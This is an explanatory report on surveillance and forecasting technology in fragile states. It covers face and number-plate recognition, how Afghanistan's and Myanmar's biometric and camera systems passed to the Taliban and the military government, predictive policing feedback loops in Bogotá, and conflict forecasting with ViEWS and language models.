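A face template contains no information about why someone is on the watchlist. If the list held 1,000 march organisers instead of 1,000 bombing suspects, the system would still recognise about 18 of the 20 listed people who pass the cameras and wrongly flag about 200 other people. The supplier may never learn that the list has changed.

Suppose that an update lets the system recognise all 20 people and cuts false matches to two a day. With the list of bombing suspects, almost everyone benefits. With the list of organisers, 198 fewer bystanders a day attract police attention, but the system also recognises the two organisers it used to miss. Accuracy protects people the police are not looking for, but it protects those on the list only if the police have a lawful reason to look for them. Even if the system tests well, the names on the list still need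 a legal check.

The software may also work better against organisers than against bombers. Grother points out that face photographs are easy to find on social media, on company websites and at conferences. Someone who speaks at rallies has probably left many recent, clear pictures. The police may have only one old photograph of a fighter from a remote valley, or none.

### Number plates

Matching a number plate is simpler than matching a face. A camera, often with an infrared lamp for use at night, photographs the vehicle. Software finds the plate, reads the characters and looks them up in a list. Because the software can require an exact match, errors don't grow as rapidly with the length of the list as they do in face matching. Mistakes come mainly from dirt, damage and characters that look alike, such as O and 0.

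A plate identifies a vehicle and not its driver, which is the larger weakness. A bomber can steal or copy a plate, while a march organiser usually drives a car registered in his own name, so police can find him through the vehicle register even without a camera. In Iran, which is not on the World Bank's list, approved volunteers use a police app called Nazer to report women without a headscarf in cars. They enter the plate number, and the app texts the registered owner a warning that police will impound the car, according to Recorded Future.

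### From a sighting to a travel history

An alert shows only that someone who resembles a listed person was at a certain place and time. Other records can turn that sighting into a travel history if they share an identity number. About 160 countries require people to show an identity card or passport to register a SIM card, and at least 35 of them also collect fingerprints, facial images or other biometric data.

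Suppose police film an unknown woman at the bus station and search the national identity register for her face. If the register holds 20 million people and each wrong face has a one-in-a-million chance (f) of scoring above the cut-off, police should expect about 20 wrong matches besides her own face. To narrow the choice, they need a stricter cut-off or other facts, such as her age and district. Once they settle on an identity number, they can look up her SIM cards and ask the phone company which masts her phone has used. They can also use hotel records to find where she slept, passenger lists to find where she flew, and her number plate to find which roads she drove on.

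The Myanmar Internet Project reported in April 2025 that Myanmar's military government had built a database that combines many of these records. According to Recorded Future, the sources include SIM registrations, identity cards, camera networks, hotel guest lists, airport passenger data and a register used for conscription. The authorities also screen travellers at checkpoints.

Police can use linked records to correct a false match. If the woman's phone was 300 kilometres away when the camera filmed her, they probably have the wrong person. But if they don't compare the times, the wrong woman's calls and hotel stays may look like further evidence against her. People also lend phones and register SIM cards for relatives, so a record under someone's name does not always show where that person was.

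Cameras can add to the history automatically when a network passes a target from one camera to the next. In *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) warn that linked networks can follow someone across a city with little human effort, and that police could match a single protest photograph against government databases. The paper combines documented and hypothetical cases, so it is better evidence of what the technology allows than of how often police use it this way.

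### Searching video by description

Newer AI models let police search video without a name, a face or a plate number. These models learn from captioned pictures and convert both images and text into lists of numbers that they can compare. The system stores these numbers for the people and vehicles in the recordings. When an officer types "man with a red cap and a green rucksack", it converts the description the same way and returns the images with the closest numbers.

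Searching footage by clothing helps when a witness saw a bomber's clothes but not his face, or when the camera filmed him from behind. Officers can find images in minutes that might have taken days of watching to find. The results are only leads, because many people may own a red cap, and the system can return its closest images even when the bomber never passed a camera. Police can then run a face search on the best picture and continue through the identity register.

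An officer can also search by description, typing "people carrying banners" or describing the dress of an ethnic minority. A judge who approves each name on a watchlist would never see such a search, because it contains no names. A safeguard would have to cover the searches themselves, for example by logging them for an independent inspector to read.

In May 2025, Human Rights Myanmar reported allegations that city cameras in Myanmar had flagged members of ethnic minorities by their clothing, and that the authorities then held them for weeks without charge. Recorded Future, which relays the report, does not identify the software involved, so it is unclear whether police typed descriptions into one of the newer models.

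## What happens when a new government inherits the system

Police need stored records to identify people by their faces, and those records can outlast the government that collected them. A government that wins an ordinary election inherits the courts and privacy laws along with the databases, but rulers who take power through a coup or rebel victory can keep the databases and ignore the laws. Afghanistan and Myanmar both had such a takeover in 2021, and the World Bank still classed both under conflict on its last combined list.

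### What passes on and what does not

A new government inherits the cameras and servers, but it also needs passwords and people to run and repair the equipment. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, describes how the Taliban tried to get them. A judge said the Taliban ordered a court administrator to hand over his password to the criminal case system. A person familiar with another system said the Taliban detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it to try to make the company continue, but the company refused.

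A new government can keep local contractors more easily than foreign ones. In Myanmar, local firms such as Fisca Security & Communication and Naung Yoe Technologies imported, installed and maintained the Chinese cameras, according to Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026). A foreign company can leave, but its data may stay behind, as happened when Norway's Telenor sold its Myanmar phone network to a military-linked buyer in 2022.

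Legal safeguards are much easier to remove than cameras. Myanmar's 2017 privacy law restricted surveillance, searches and seizures without a warrant. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the military suspended key sections of it on 13 February 2021, twelve days after the coup, and further sections in August 2025. Afghanistan had no data protection law when the Taliban took power.

The people who might enforce a safeguard may also be unable to do so after a change of government. Human Rights Watch interviewed six Afghan judges about the biometric systems, and three of them were in hiding inside the country. A rule that a judge must approve every name on a watchlist offers little protection when the judges are hiding from the people who run the watchlist.

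### Afghanistan's biometric records

The Afghan republic and its foreign backers collected biometric data to keep insurgents out of the security forces, prevent payroll fraud and issue identity cards. The US military set up its own system in 2004 and, according to the journalist Annie Jacobsen, aimed to cover 80% of the population. Western governments and international bodies, including the World Bank, funded or helped build other systems. Human Rights Watch examined six systems and found that the evidence about the Taliban's access varied widely between them.

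| System | Main contents | Evidence of Taliban access by March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Fingerprints, iris scans, photographs, religion, ethnicity, profession | A Taliban commander claimed to be using national systems, without details |
| US military database | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including suspects and people on US-funded projects | The Taliban reportedly captured handheld scanners with some records stored on them |
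| Afghan police and army biometric database | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of soldiers and police | Unknown |
| Army and police pay system | Biometrics, addresses, relatives, people who vouched for recruits | Accounts conflict |
| Intelligence agency payroll | Personal details of staff | A former official said that the Taliban had seized equipment, which Human Rights Watch could not verify |
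| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families, number plates | Judges believed the Taliban were using it, without direct proof |

Accounts conflict most over whether the Taliban gained access to the pay system. It held about half a million records, which officials kept from the day each person enlisted, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*. An unnamed former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. The adviser had heard this from technology officers in the two ministries and a senior employee of the contractor, who believed that the US had taken the servers out of the country.

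A later British review took the opposite view. In 2025 the UK government asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant with a background in intelligence, to assess the danger created by a leaked list of Afghans seeking relocation to Britain. Rimmer (2025) wrote in *The Independent Policy Review* that the Taliban had obtained the ministries' payroll, pension and service files. He added that the Taliban were believed to have obtained all the former government's biometric data too, but did not say who believed this or why. He described much of his evidence as anecdotal.

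Both accounts of the pay system could be partly right. Rimmer notes that the Taliban obtained records from Kabul Bank, through which soldiers and police received their wages, and from the military hospitals that treated them. Even if the US removed the pay system's servers in time, the Taliban could have used the bank's records to learn who had been on the payroll.

The captured scanners may also hold copies of personal data. Two US military officers told Human Rights Watch that both generations of the device could store at least several thousand profiles locally, including which US agency a person worked for. According to the US digital rights group EFF, some sources thought the devices would be of limited use because they drew on data stored elsewhere.

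The Taliban have tried to use such a device. A former army commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. They threatened to kill him if the scan confirmed he had been in the military. It produced no match, and they released him. If the army had enrolled him, the result suggests that the device could not reach the army's records on that occasion.

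Other cases suggest, but do not prove, that the Taliban used inherited files. A judge who had worked against domestic violence said that Taliban members searched her home and then her mother's. She believed that only the Supreme Court's system held her mother's address. Members of a Telegram group for judges reported that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a colleague at a passport office in Bamiyan, where he was trying to renew his passport so he could leave.

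The Taliban have other ways to find people. Rimmer points out that neighbours and relatives often know who worked for the old government, and Afghans in Britain told him that the Taliban made heavy use of social media. By spring 2025 he had found little evidence of a sustained campaign against the group he was studying, but killings have continued. The Afghan human rights group Rawadari documented 91 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 the year before. The Independent and Lighthouse Reports counted more than 100 former members of the Afghan forces killed since 2023. These totals do not show how the killers found their victims, so it is unknown how many would have survived if the records had been destroyed.

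The records can harm people even if the Taliban never open them. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* (2022) reported that tens of thousands of people were still hiding a year after the takeover because they feared digital records would identify them.

### Kabul's cameras

The Taliban inherited few cameras. Kabul had 850 under the previous government, and the number has since risen to 90,000, according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Expands Mass Surveillance In Kabul With 90,000 CCTV Cameras, Reports BBC*. Even if every old camera still works, the Taliban built more than 99% of the present network.

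The larger numbers come from the Taliban and are not quite consistent. In August 2023 the interior ministry gave a figure of 62,000 cameras. Siddique, in *The Azadi Briefing*, reported that these were already installed in Kabul, while Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (2023) described them as planned for Kabul and other areas. In July 2024 the ministry announced a figure of 90,000 for Kabul, according to The Sun Daily's *90,000 CCTV cameras installed in Afghanistan’s Kabul* (2024), but police gave Pajhwok Afghan News a total of about 85,000.

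Some of the growth may also reflect a different way of counting. In 2022 a police spokesman, Khalid Zadran, said a campaign had put cameras in more than 2,000 houses in one police district, according to KabulNow's *Taliban Spokesman* (2022). If the 90,000 includes household cameras and the 850 does not, the figures are not comparable. Zadran called the household cameras voluntary. But according to NDTV's *How Taliban's New Surveillance Network Is Monitoring Millions Closely* (2025), a woman in central Kabul told the BBC that officials had demanded thousands of afghanis from families and threatened to cut off their water and electricity within three days if they did not pay.

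The Taliban may have inherited a plan for where to put new cameras, which would be more useful to them than the old cameras. Abdul Mateen Qani, the interior ministry's spokesman, told Reuters that the ministry was drawing up a security map of Kabul and already had two others, one that the US had made for the previous government and one from Türkiye. He also said that the new network could reuse the American plan, according to the Reuters report, published in Dawn as *Taliban looking to emulate US mass surveillance network* (2023). The report does not describe how closely the ministry would follow the plan, and the US State Department said that it was not working with the Taliban.

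The ministry has not disclosed where it got the new cameras, according to Siddique. Bloomberg reported in August 2023 that Huawei had reached a verbal agreement with the Taliban to install a system. Qani described only a "simple chat" and said there was no contract. Huawei told Reuters that "no plan was discussed" at the meeting.

BBC reporters who visited the police control room saw officers watching live footage from thousands of cameras. One corner of a screen showed people's faces, sorted by age, gender and whether they had a beard or a mask. Software can sort faces this way without identifying anyone, so the display does not show whether police match passers-by against a watchlist or have connected the cameras to the republic's biometric records.

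Police say the cameras help them fight crime. Amnesty International warned that the cameras could also help the Taliban enforce their restrictions on women in public places. The Taliban told the BBC that only the city police use the system, not the morality police. No independent inspector can check this, and the design of a camera network would not prevent one force from passing footage to the other.

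### Myanmar's Safe City

Myanmar's elected government began the Safe City project that the military later expanded. Yangon had around 3,000 cameras in 1,000 locations before 2021, according to Fulcrum. The Chinese companies Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua supplied cameras with face recognition, number-plate readers and software for monitoring them centrally. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the military has since been extending the project in Yangon, Mandalay and the capital, Naypyidaw, and plans to cover every state and region.

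The elected government had also introduced SIM registration in 2016, which linked people to their phone numbers, and announced plans for a national biometric database in 2019. Biometric Update's *Myanmar to introduce mandatory biometric data collection for massive national database* reported objections at the time. Vicky Bowman of the Myanmar Centre for Responsible Business wanted the authorities to explain why they needed the data and how they would use them. The army took power little more than a year later and could then decide how to use the data.

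Fulcrum reports that since 2021 the authorities have arrested protesters after matching their faces in camera footage, but it gives no count. It is hard to tell how much the inherited cameras contributed to these arrests, because the military quickly added its own.

### The identity database and the checkpoint system

In 2022 Myanmar's military government began to build a national identity database. The immigration ministry copied in old paper records for what it claimed were 52 million citizens, almost the whole population. It then began scanning the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over the age of 10. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) could establish only that at least millions of people had been scanned. Fulcrum describes all 52 million entries as biometric records, but according to Frontier Myanmar many are typed copies of old forms, with no fingerprint or iris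 scan.

Those forms were full of mistakes. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that staff entering the data "often had to guess what was written". The records of people who have since registered their biometrics are better, but many others still contain errors.

The database also marks people who are wanted for arrest. Officials have checked travellers against it at airports and passport offices since at least 2023, and in March 2025 police began to do so at highway checkpoints. They use a tool usually called the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). An officer enters the details from a traveller's identity card on a tablet or computer to look the person up. If the record is marked, the officer can arrest the person on the spot.

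Human Rights Myanmar describes a more advanced system that can identify someone from a face alone, but Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were in practice checking personal details by hand. A lookup by identity number needs no AI and avoids the thousands of false matches that a face search against a long watchlist can produce, but it repeats any mistake in the record.

Police may choose whom to check before they use the tablet. A former medical student who had joined the civil disobedience movement told Frontier Myanmar that an officer had checked only some of the passengers on her bus. The driver's assistant later told her that the officer had picked young people from regions where the armed resistance was strong.

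The best-known figure for the system's results is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025. Human Rights Myanmar cites the military, which said the system had flagged 1,657 "fugitives" whose images matched its records. Frontier Myanmar, citing Eleven Media, says police in Mandalay Region alone made the arrests. If that is right, police there arrested about 22 people a day, and the national total could be much higher. The 1,657 also included people described as common criminals and alleged deserters, so the figure is not a count of political arrests. The military has not published the charges or said how many of these people police would have caught without the system.

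Some individual cases are clearly political. Police arrested a university student in Shan State for "financing terrorism", an offence entered against her name three years earlier without her knowledge. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) reports that a family from the civil disobedience movement was detained at a checkpoint in Mandalay Region.

Mizzima reports that the system holds data on about 50,000 targeted people. That estimate comes from the Spring Revolution Database, a group that collects evidence of the military's crimes for use in court. Fulcrum gives the same number without naming a source, so its figure may not be independent.

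Accounts of who supplied the checkpoint system also conflict. Khit Thit Media reported Russian help, while other outlets named Huawei. The Spring Revolution Database describes a Russian application that runs on facial recognition and biometric data from Huawei. Frontier Myanmar could not confirm any of these accounts. The evidence is better for some other parts of the identity system. The Indian company Mantra confirmed in 2022 that it had supplied fingerprint scanners for border control, according to Biometric Update's *Fingerprint biometric scanners from Mantra coming to Myanmar border control*. Space War cites a state newspaper's report that the immigration minister had asked China for help with electronic identity cards.

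The government has not kept tight control of the checkpoint system. Brokers with government contacts will look someone up in the database for a fee. One teacher from the civil disobedience movement paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about $16, and learned to his relief that his record was not flagged. A bomber could use the same service to check whether he had been flagged. Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* reported that local people linked the scanners to more extortion at checkpoints and more arrests.

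Police may rely less on manual checks now than they did in mid-2025. In *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026) cite reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints but consider the system's full effect hard to measure. A security industry insider told Fulcrum that the military had yet to integrate the system fully. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026), by the conflict monitor ACLED, describes it as in use alongside AI-enabled cameras and reports a rise in targeted arrests. Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, became civilian president in April 2026, so a formally civilian government now controls the database.

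### Limiting what a new government can inherit

Governments, funders and suppliers could plan for a hostile takeover when they design a system, but they seem to have done little of this in Afghanistan. No operator of the US military's handheld scanners received instructions on limiting the danger from a lost device, according to internal documents cited in Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people’s lives*.

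Deletion is the most obvious measure. Rimmer reports that Afghan military units destroyed computers and burned documents to keep them from the Taliban. The central files survived, along with copies at the bank and the hospitals. Deletion protects the people in a database only if someone finds and destroys every copy, probably within days and while colleagues are fleeing.

Deleting data can also do harm if the government is still fighting. The US paid for the Afghan pay system to stop officers claiming wages for nonexistent "ghost soldiers", according to Red Sky Alliance's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban*. A ministry that wipes its payroll too early may be unable to pay the troops defending the capital. If it wipes its records of captured bombers, a successor with a legitimate need for them will have to rebuild them. Courts may also lose evidence against officials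 who abused the system.

**Short retention** avoids a last-minute rush to erase data because the system deletes old records every day. If the cameras at a bus station log 200,000 faces a day, a new government inherits 6 million sightings under a 30-day limit, compared with 146 million under a two-year limit. The larger set is enough to reconstruct who attended opposition meetings long before the coup. But short retention also makes investigations harder. Investigators may learn only after three months that a bomber had visited the station to prepare an attack, when the records are already gone. A court could let them preserve particular recordings, but these exceptions might multiply.

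The ministry has to keep payroll records for current staff, so retention limits mainly protect former staff. It could still delete details it no longer needs, such as the names of elders who vouched for a recruit years ago, and avoid collecting some details in the first place. Some Afghans withheld their real occupations themselves. A former deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the judges who spoke to Human Rights Watch had not declared their profession. An identity card can work without the holder's occupation, so leaving it out would have reduced security only slightly.

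**Divided storage** keeps parts of the data in different places, so that whoever captures one office or device does not get everything. Afghanistan had two partial versions. Regional offices could open only the identity records of people from their own region, but authorised staff in Kabul could see everyone's, so the division offered little protection once the capital fell. Newer US scanners could connect to the internet, so they stored less data locally than older models.

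A scanner that stores no data locally can't check identities on a road with no signal, which is where a patrol may most need to identify a fighter. Keeping the main database abroad also gives a foreign government lasting control over the data. Afghans whose records stayed on US servers were safer from the Taliban but had no practical way to get them corrected or deleted.

**Remote disabling** would let a supplier or foreign partner switch off a system after a takeover. The closest known case is the Afghan pay system, whose servers were reportedly removed, with access blocked a week before Kabul fell. If this is true, the republic lost its personnel system while it was still at war. The company that refused to maintain an Afghan system under the Taliban tried a slower method, leaving the equipment to break down. Neglect can shut down a large system, as it did with Nigeria's camera network,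 but a database may remain readable for years.

A switch that works from abroad is itself a security risk. Someone who steals the codes could turn off a city's cameras just before a bombing, and a government may not want to buy equipment that a foreign company can disable during a dispute. The switch also helps only if its holder is willing to use it. Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua supplied the cameras for Myanmar's Safe City, and a switch they controlled would have helped the protesters only if the companies had been prepared to cut off the army.

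## How predictive policing and violence forecasting work on poor data

Governments also use old records to estimate where violence will happen next. Predictive policing software ranks parts of a city by expected crime (place forecasts) and individuals by their risk of offending (person forecasts). Conflict forecasts estimate how many people will die in fighting in a country or district over the coming months.

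All of these forecasts are based on records of past violence, which omit many incidents. Colombia, where other armed groups fought on after the government made peace with the largest rebel group in 2016, has better crime data than most fragile states. Even there, victims report only 29% of crimes to the police, according to survey figures in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025). The reporting rate is 16% in rural areas and 7% for extortion.

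### From a crime report to a patrol

A forecast of where crime will happen starts with reports from victims and witnesses. Police record the type, place and time of each crime. Software divides the city into a grid, often with cells a few hundred metres wide, and assigns each crime to a cell. It then gives every cell a risk score, usually the number of crimes predicted there for the next day.

PredPol, a well-known American product, uses a method from the study of earthquakes. A burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in area r at time t as:

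λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's usual level of crime, and the sum covers every past crime there, at times t_i. The number θ is how many further crimes one crime triggers on average, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a cell usually has 0.1 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A single crime raises the score by about 27% the next day, but by less than 2% a month later.

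A commander sends patrols to the cells with the highest scores, and the officers record the offences they find. If those records go into the same database, they raise the scores of cells that already had patrols. The formula uses only recorded incidents, so a cell where frightened victims report nothing gets the same low score as a peaceful one.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose districts A and B each suffer 100 crimes a month. Victims report 60 of the crimes in A but only 30 in B, where people trust the police less. The city has six patrols, and each finds five unreported crimes a month.

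If the commander divides the patrols in proportion to the reports, A gets four and B gets two. The patrols add 20 records in A and 10 in B, for totals of 80 and 40. The ratio is still two to one, so the commander splits the patrols the same way the next month, and the new records do not correct the imbalance. In practice, each patrol in B might find more crimes than one in A, because more go unreported there, which would narrow the gap a little.

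The error grows if all six patrols go to the top-ranked district, A. They add 30 records there, so the totals become 90 and 30, and A appears to have three times as much crime as B. No officer goes to B, so the police can't discover anything there that would change the ranking.

| How police use the records | Patrols in A and B | Crimes counted in A and B | A's apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split patrols by records, add discoveries | 4 and 2 | 80 and 40 | 67% |
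| Send all patrols to the top district, add discoveries | 6 and 0 | 90 and 30 | 75% |
| Rank on citizens' reports only | 4 and 2 | 60 and 30 | 67% |
| Divide citizens' reports by the reporting rate | 3 and 3 | 100 and 100 | 50% |

Separating patrol discoveries from citizens' reports stops A's lead from growing, because police activity no longer affects the ranking. The original error remains, and correcting it requires a survey of victims to establish that they report 60% of crimes in A and 30% in B.

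Software can still learn from patrol discoveries if it corrects for where the patrols went. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of each district's discoveries equal to its share of the patrols. With four patrols in A and two in B, the software would keep a third of A's 20 discoveries and two-thirds of B's 10. That leaves about 6.7 in each district, as it should, because the two have equal crime. The method can't work if every patrol goes to A, so police would have to keep some patrols in low-ranked districts to learn what happens there.

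Without such a correction, small differences between areas can have large effects on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues analysed a model in which one officer chooses between two areas each day, with odds based on the crimes found in each so far. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. They also ran simulations using drug-use estimates for Oakland, California. A fair division between the two districts with the most recorded incidents would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, but the uncorrected model eventually sent all of them there. Adding citizens' reports reduced the error but did not remove it.

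The correction brought the split close to the right figure in these simulations. However, the researchers assumed that citizens report crime at the same rate everywhere, and they acknowledge that the correction may fail where reporting rates differ.

### Bogotá's unreported crimes

Companies that sell the software have answered such criticism by pointing out that they use victims' reports and leave out arrests and drug offences. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether that is enough. It used a 2014 survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá whether they had been victims of a crime and, if so, whether they had reported it. The share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

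The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's survey results, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to those used for earthquakes on about four years of the data. For each of the next 189 days, it picked the 50 riskiest one-kilometre squares, about 6% of the city. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

When the model was trained on all crimes, it gave each district about the right number of hot spots. When it was trained only on reported crimes, Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime to the police, got 126.1%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A much simpler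 model, based on a moving average of past crime, had similar errors.

Akpinar and colleagues then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, as in the last row of the table above. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong squares. One rate for a whole district cannot show which streets have the most unreported crime. To show that, a survey would have to cover hundreds of small areas, which a government at war is unlikely to manage.

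The direction of the error can also change over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, raises the possibility that a shift in recorded crime between neighbourhoods could reverse which ones the software disadvantages. Better policing can cause such a shift, because victims who come to trust the police report more crime even if the amount of crime stays the same. For this reason, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of Bolivia, keeps actual and reported crime separate.

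Officers may also reject a corrected forecast. Captains in Colombia's national police often decide where patrols go, and a preliminary draft by González and colleagues describes an experiment with 182 of them. The captains saw the number of crime reports from two fictitious neighbourhoods and could look up the share of crimes reported in each. For instance, a neighbourhood with 100 reports and a 50% reporting rate has more crime (200 incidents) than one with 120 reports and a 75% rate (160 incidents).

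The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the reporting rates made no difference to the answer, but only 41% of the time when they did, worse than tossing a coin. More than a third chose not to look at the rates, although doing so was free. An algorithm that corrected for the rates did not improve the average result, because the captains who ignored the rates also overruled the algorithm.

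### What extra patrols achieve

Even a perfect map of crime helps only if patrols reduce crime. In 2016 Bogotá tested whether they do by randomly assigning 1,919 streets with moderate or high crime to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*). Officers visited the streets with extra patrols about six times a day for roughly 15 minutes each time, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by CEBCP, an American research centre on crime policy.

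Crime on the treated streets fell modestly at most, and property crime moved to nearby streets. In an earlier version of the study, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) ruled out a reduction in total crime of more than 2–3% from patrols and services combined. They also found signs of a 5% fall in murders and rapes across the city, though they call this evidence only suggestive. If real, that fall would matter more than preventing many thefts.

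Akpinar and colleagues cite two randomised American trials with conflicting results. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in short-lived hot spots and 24% in long-lasting ones, with no sign that it had moved elsewhere. The trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a fall.

A visible patrol may deter violence committed in anger more easily than planned crime, which could explain the Bogotá results. Bombings are planned, so a patrol outside one bus station may only lead the bombers to choose another. Studies of cameras also have to check for this kind of displacement.

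### Local violence in Liberia

If police records are poor, researchers can ask residents about violence instead. Blair, Blattman and Hartman did this in Liberia for *Predicting Local Violence* (2014). Two civil wars had ended there by 2003, and UN peacekeepers were still present. They surveyed 242 towns and villages in three counties. In each, they interviewed about 20 residents and four local leaders, and asked the leaders about seven kinds of violence, including murder, rape, ethnic clashes and trial by ordeal.

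The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict violence in 2010 from 2008 data on 56 possible risk factors, such as population, ethnic mix, crop failure and distance from a road. They published forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data, so they could not adjust the models to fit the result.

Their preferred model, a lasso regression, which drops weak predictors, flagged 88% of the places that had violence in 2012. To do so, it flagged 79% of all the places in the study, with about 4.5 false alarms for every correct flag. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of places.

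| Method | Violent places flagged, of 40 | Peaceful places flagged, of 202 | Share of flagged places with violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 35 | 157 | 18% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 37 | 131 | 22% |
| Neural network | 25 | 96 | 21% |
| Assume that violence recurs where it happened in 2010 | 15 | 27 | 36% |

About 17% of places picked at random would have had violence, so a place on the lasso list was only slightly more dangerous than average. Simply assuming that violence would recur produced a much shorter and more accurate list, but missed 25 of the 40 violent places. The researchers chose to accept many false alarms because they considered a missed outbreak worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable if the response is a visit from a mediator, but a poor police force can't station officers in 192 of 242 villages.

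The forecasts were somewhat better than guessing. A common measure of a forecast's quality is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen violent place above a randomly chosen peaceful one. Guessing scores 50%, and the lasso model scored 65%. In the published version of the study, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2017) report scores from 65% to 74%, depending on how they defined violence. County officials had nominated the places in the study as prone to disputes, so the models might perform differently in a typical sample of villages.

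Ethnic divisions predicted violence better than economic shocks did. The strongest predictor in the lasso model was whether a minority group had a place in the local leadership, and violence was more common in places where one did. Blair and colleagues warn that this does not show that sharing power causes violence, since past conflict may have led to both. A commander who saw only the risk factors could still treat a village's minority leaders as a threat.

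### A thin record of police use

None of these studies followed police in a fragile state who used forecasting software from day to day. The Liberian forecasts were a research test, the Bogotá hot spots came from simulated crimes, and the Bogotá trial tested patrols. The closest documented routine is in Colombia, where station commanders regularly receive summaries of where crimes were reported and make their own predictions from them. The summaries combine all types of crime into one number, so a stolen phone counts as much as a murder.

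Police in fragile states may use such software more than the few documented cases suggest, because contracts as secret as those in Nigeria and Mauritius could include it without the public knowing. But little published evidence so far supports claims that it has reduced crime in these countries or filled their prisons.

### Forecasting armed conflict

Conflict forecasts are better documented, because universities make many of them and publish the results. Every month, ViEWS, one of the systems the World Bank consults, forecasts deaths in conflicts involving a government up to three years ahead. It covers countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, grid squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator.

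ViEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), which helps run it. Large wars often continue from one year to the next, which makes the deadliest countries easier to predict. The forecasts tend to be too low. For 2026 the system projected 4,300 deaths in Sudan, although about 7,200 people had died there in 2025, and the projection had more than doubled within a month.

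New wars are much harder to foresee. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, report that 87% of monthly conflict figures for countries and 99% of those for grid squares are zero. A model that predicts peace in every square will therefore be right 99% of the time but never give a warning. In an earlier ViEWS competition, most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, used two decades of detailed data from Colombia and Indonesia. Their models reliably identified places with persistent violence but predicted new outbreaks poorly.

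ViEWS now asks forecasters for the probabilities of a range of outcomes. One district may be almost certain to have a single death next month, while another has a 1% chance of a massacre that kills 100. Both have an expected toll of about one death, but only the second needs an urgent visit from someone who could prevent a massacre.

Forecasting methods continue to improve. The model in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) was substantially more accurate than the official ViEWS baseline at one to twelve months ahead, although its short-term forecasts still depended mostly on recent violence in the same area and nearby. The model in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) clearly beat its benchmarks in comparisons limited to countries and years with violence.

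General-purpose language models can have a different weakness, because they learn from news that covers some wars far more than others. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted 0.29 English-language articles per conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova then asked two models from 2024 whether deaths would rise by more than 30% in a given country and month. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five rises that occurred.

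A simple regression that used only the previous month's pattern of violence, without the country's name, did better overall than either language model. Giving the language models recent event counts made their overall results worse. Newer models may perform better, but an aid agency or ministry would need to test them on the country where it works before relying on them.

### The same forecast for a mediator and an army

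Suppose a good forecast gives each of ten districts a 30% chance of deadly fighting in the next three months. On average, three of them will have fighting if nobody intervenes. A mediator who visits all ten will spend some time and money on about seven unnecessary trips. An army that sends troops to all ten will set up checkpoints and search homes in about seven districts that would have stayed peaceful.

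The searches may start a fight. Any deaths will then enter the records and raise the next forecast, as patrol discoveries did in district A. The danger is greater where the army is already a party to the conflict. Still, a quick deployment could sometimes stop an armed group that has decided to attack, which mediators can't do. In 2010, a girl's murder in one of the Liberian study villages led to ethnic riots across the county.

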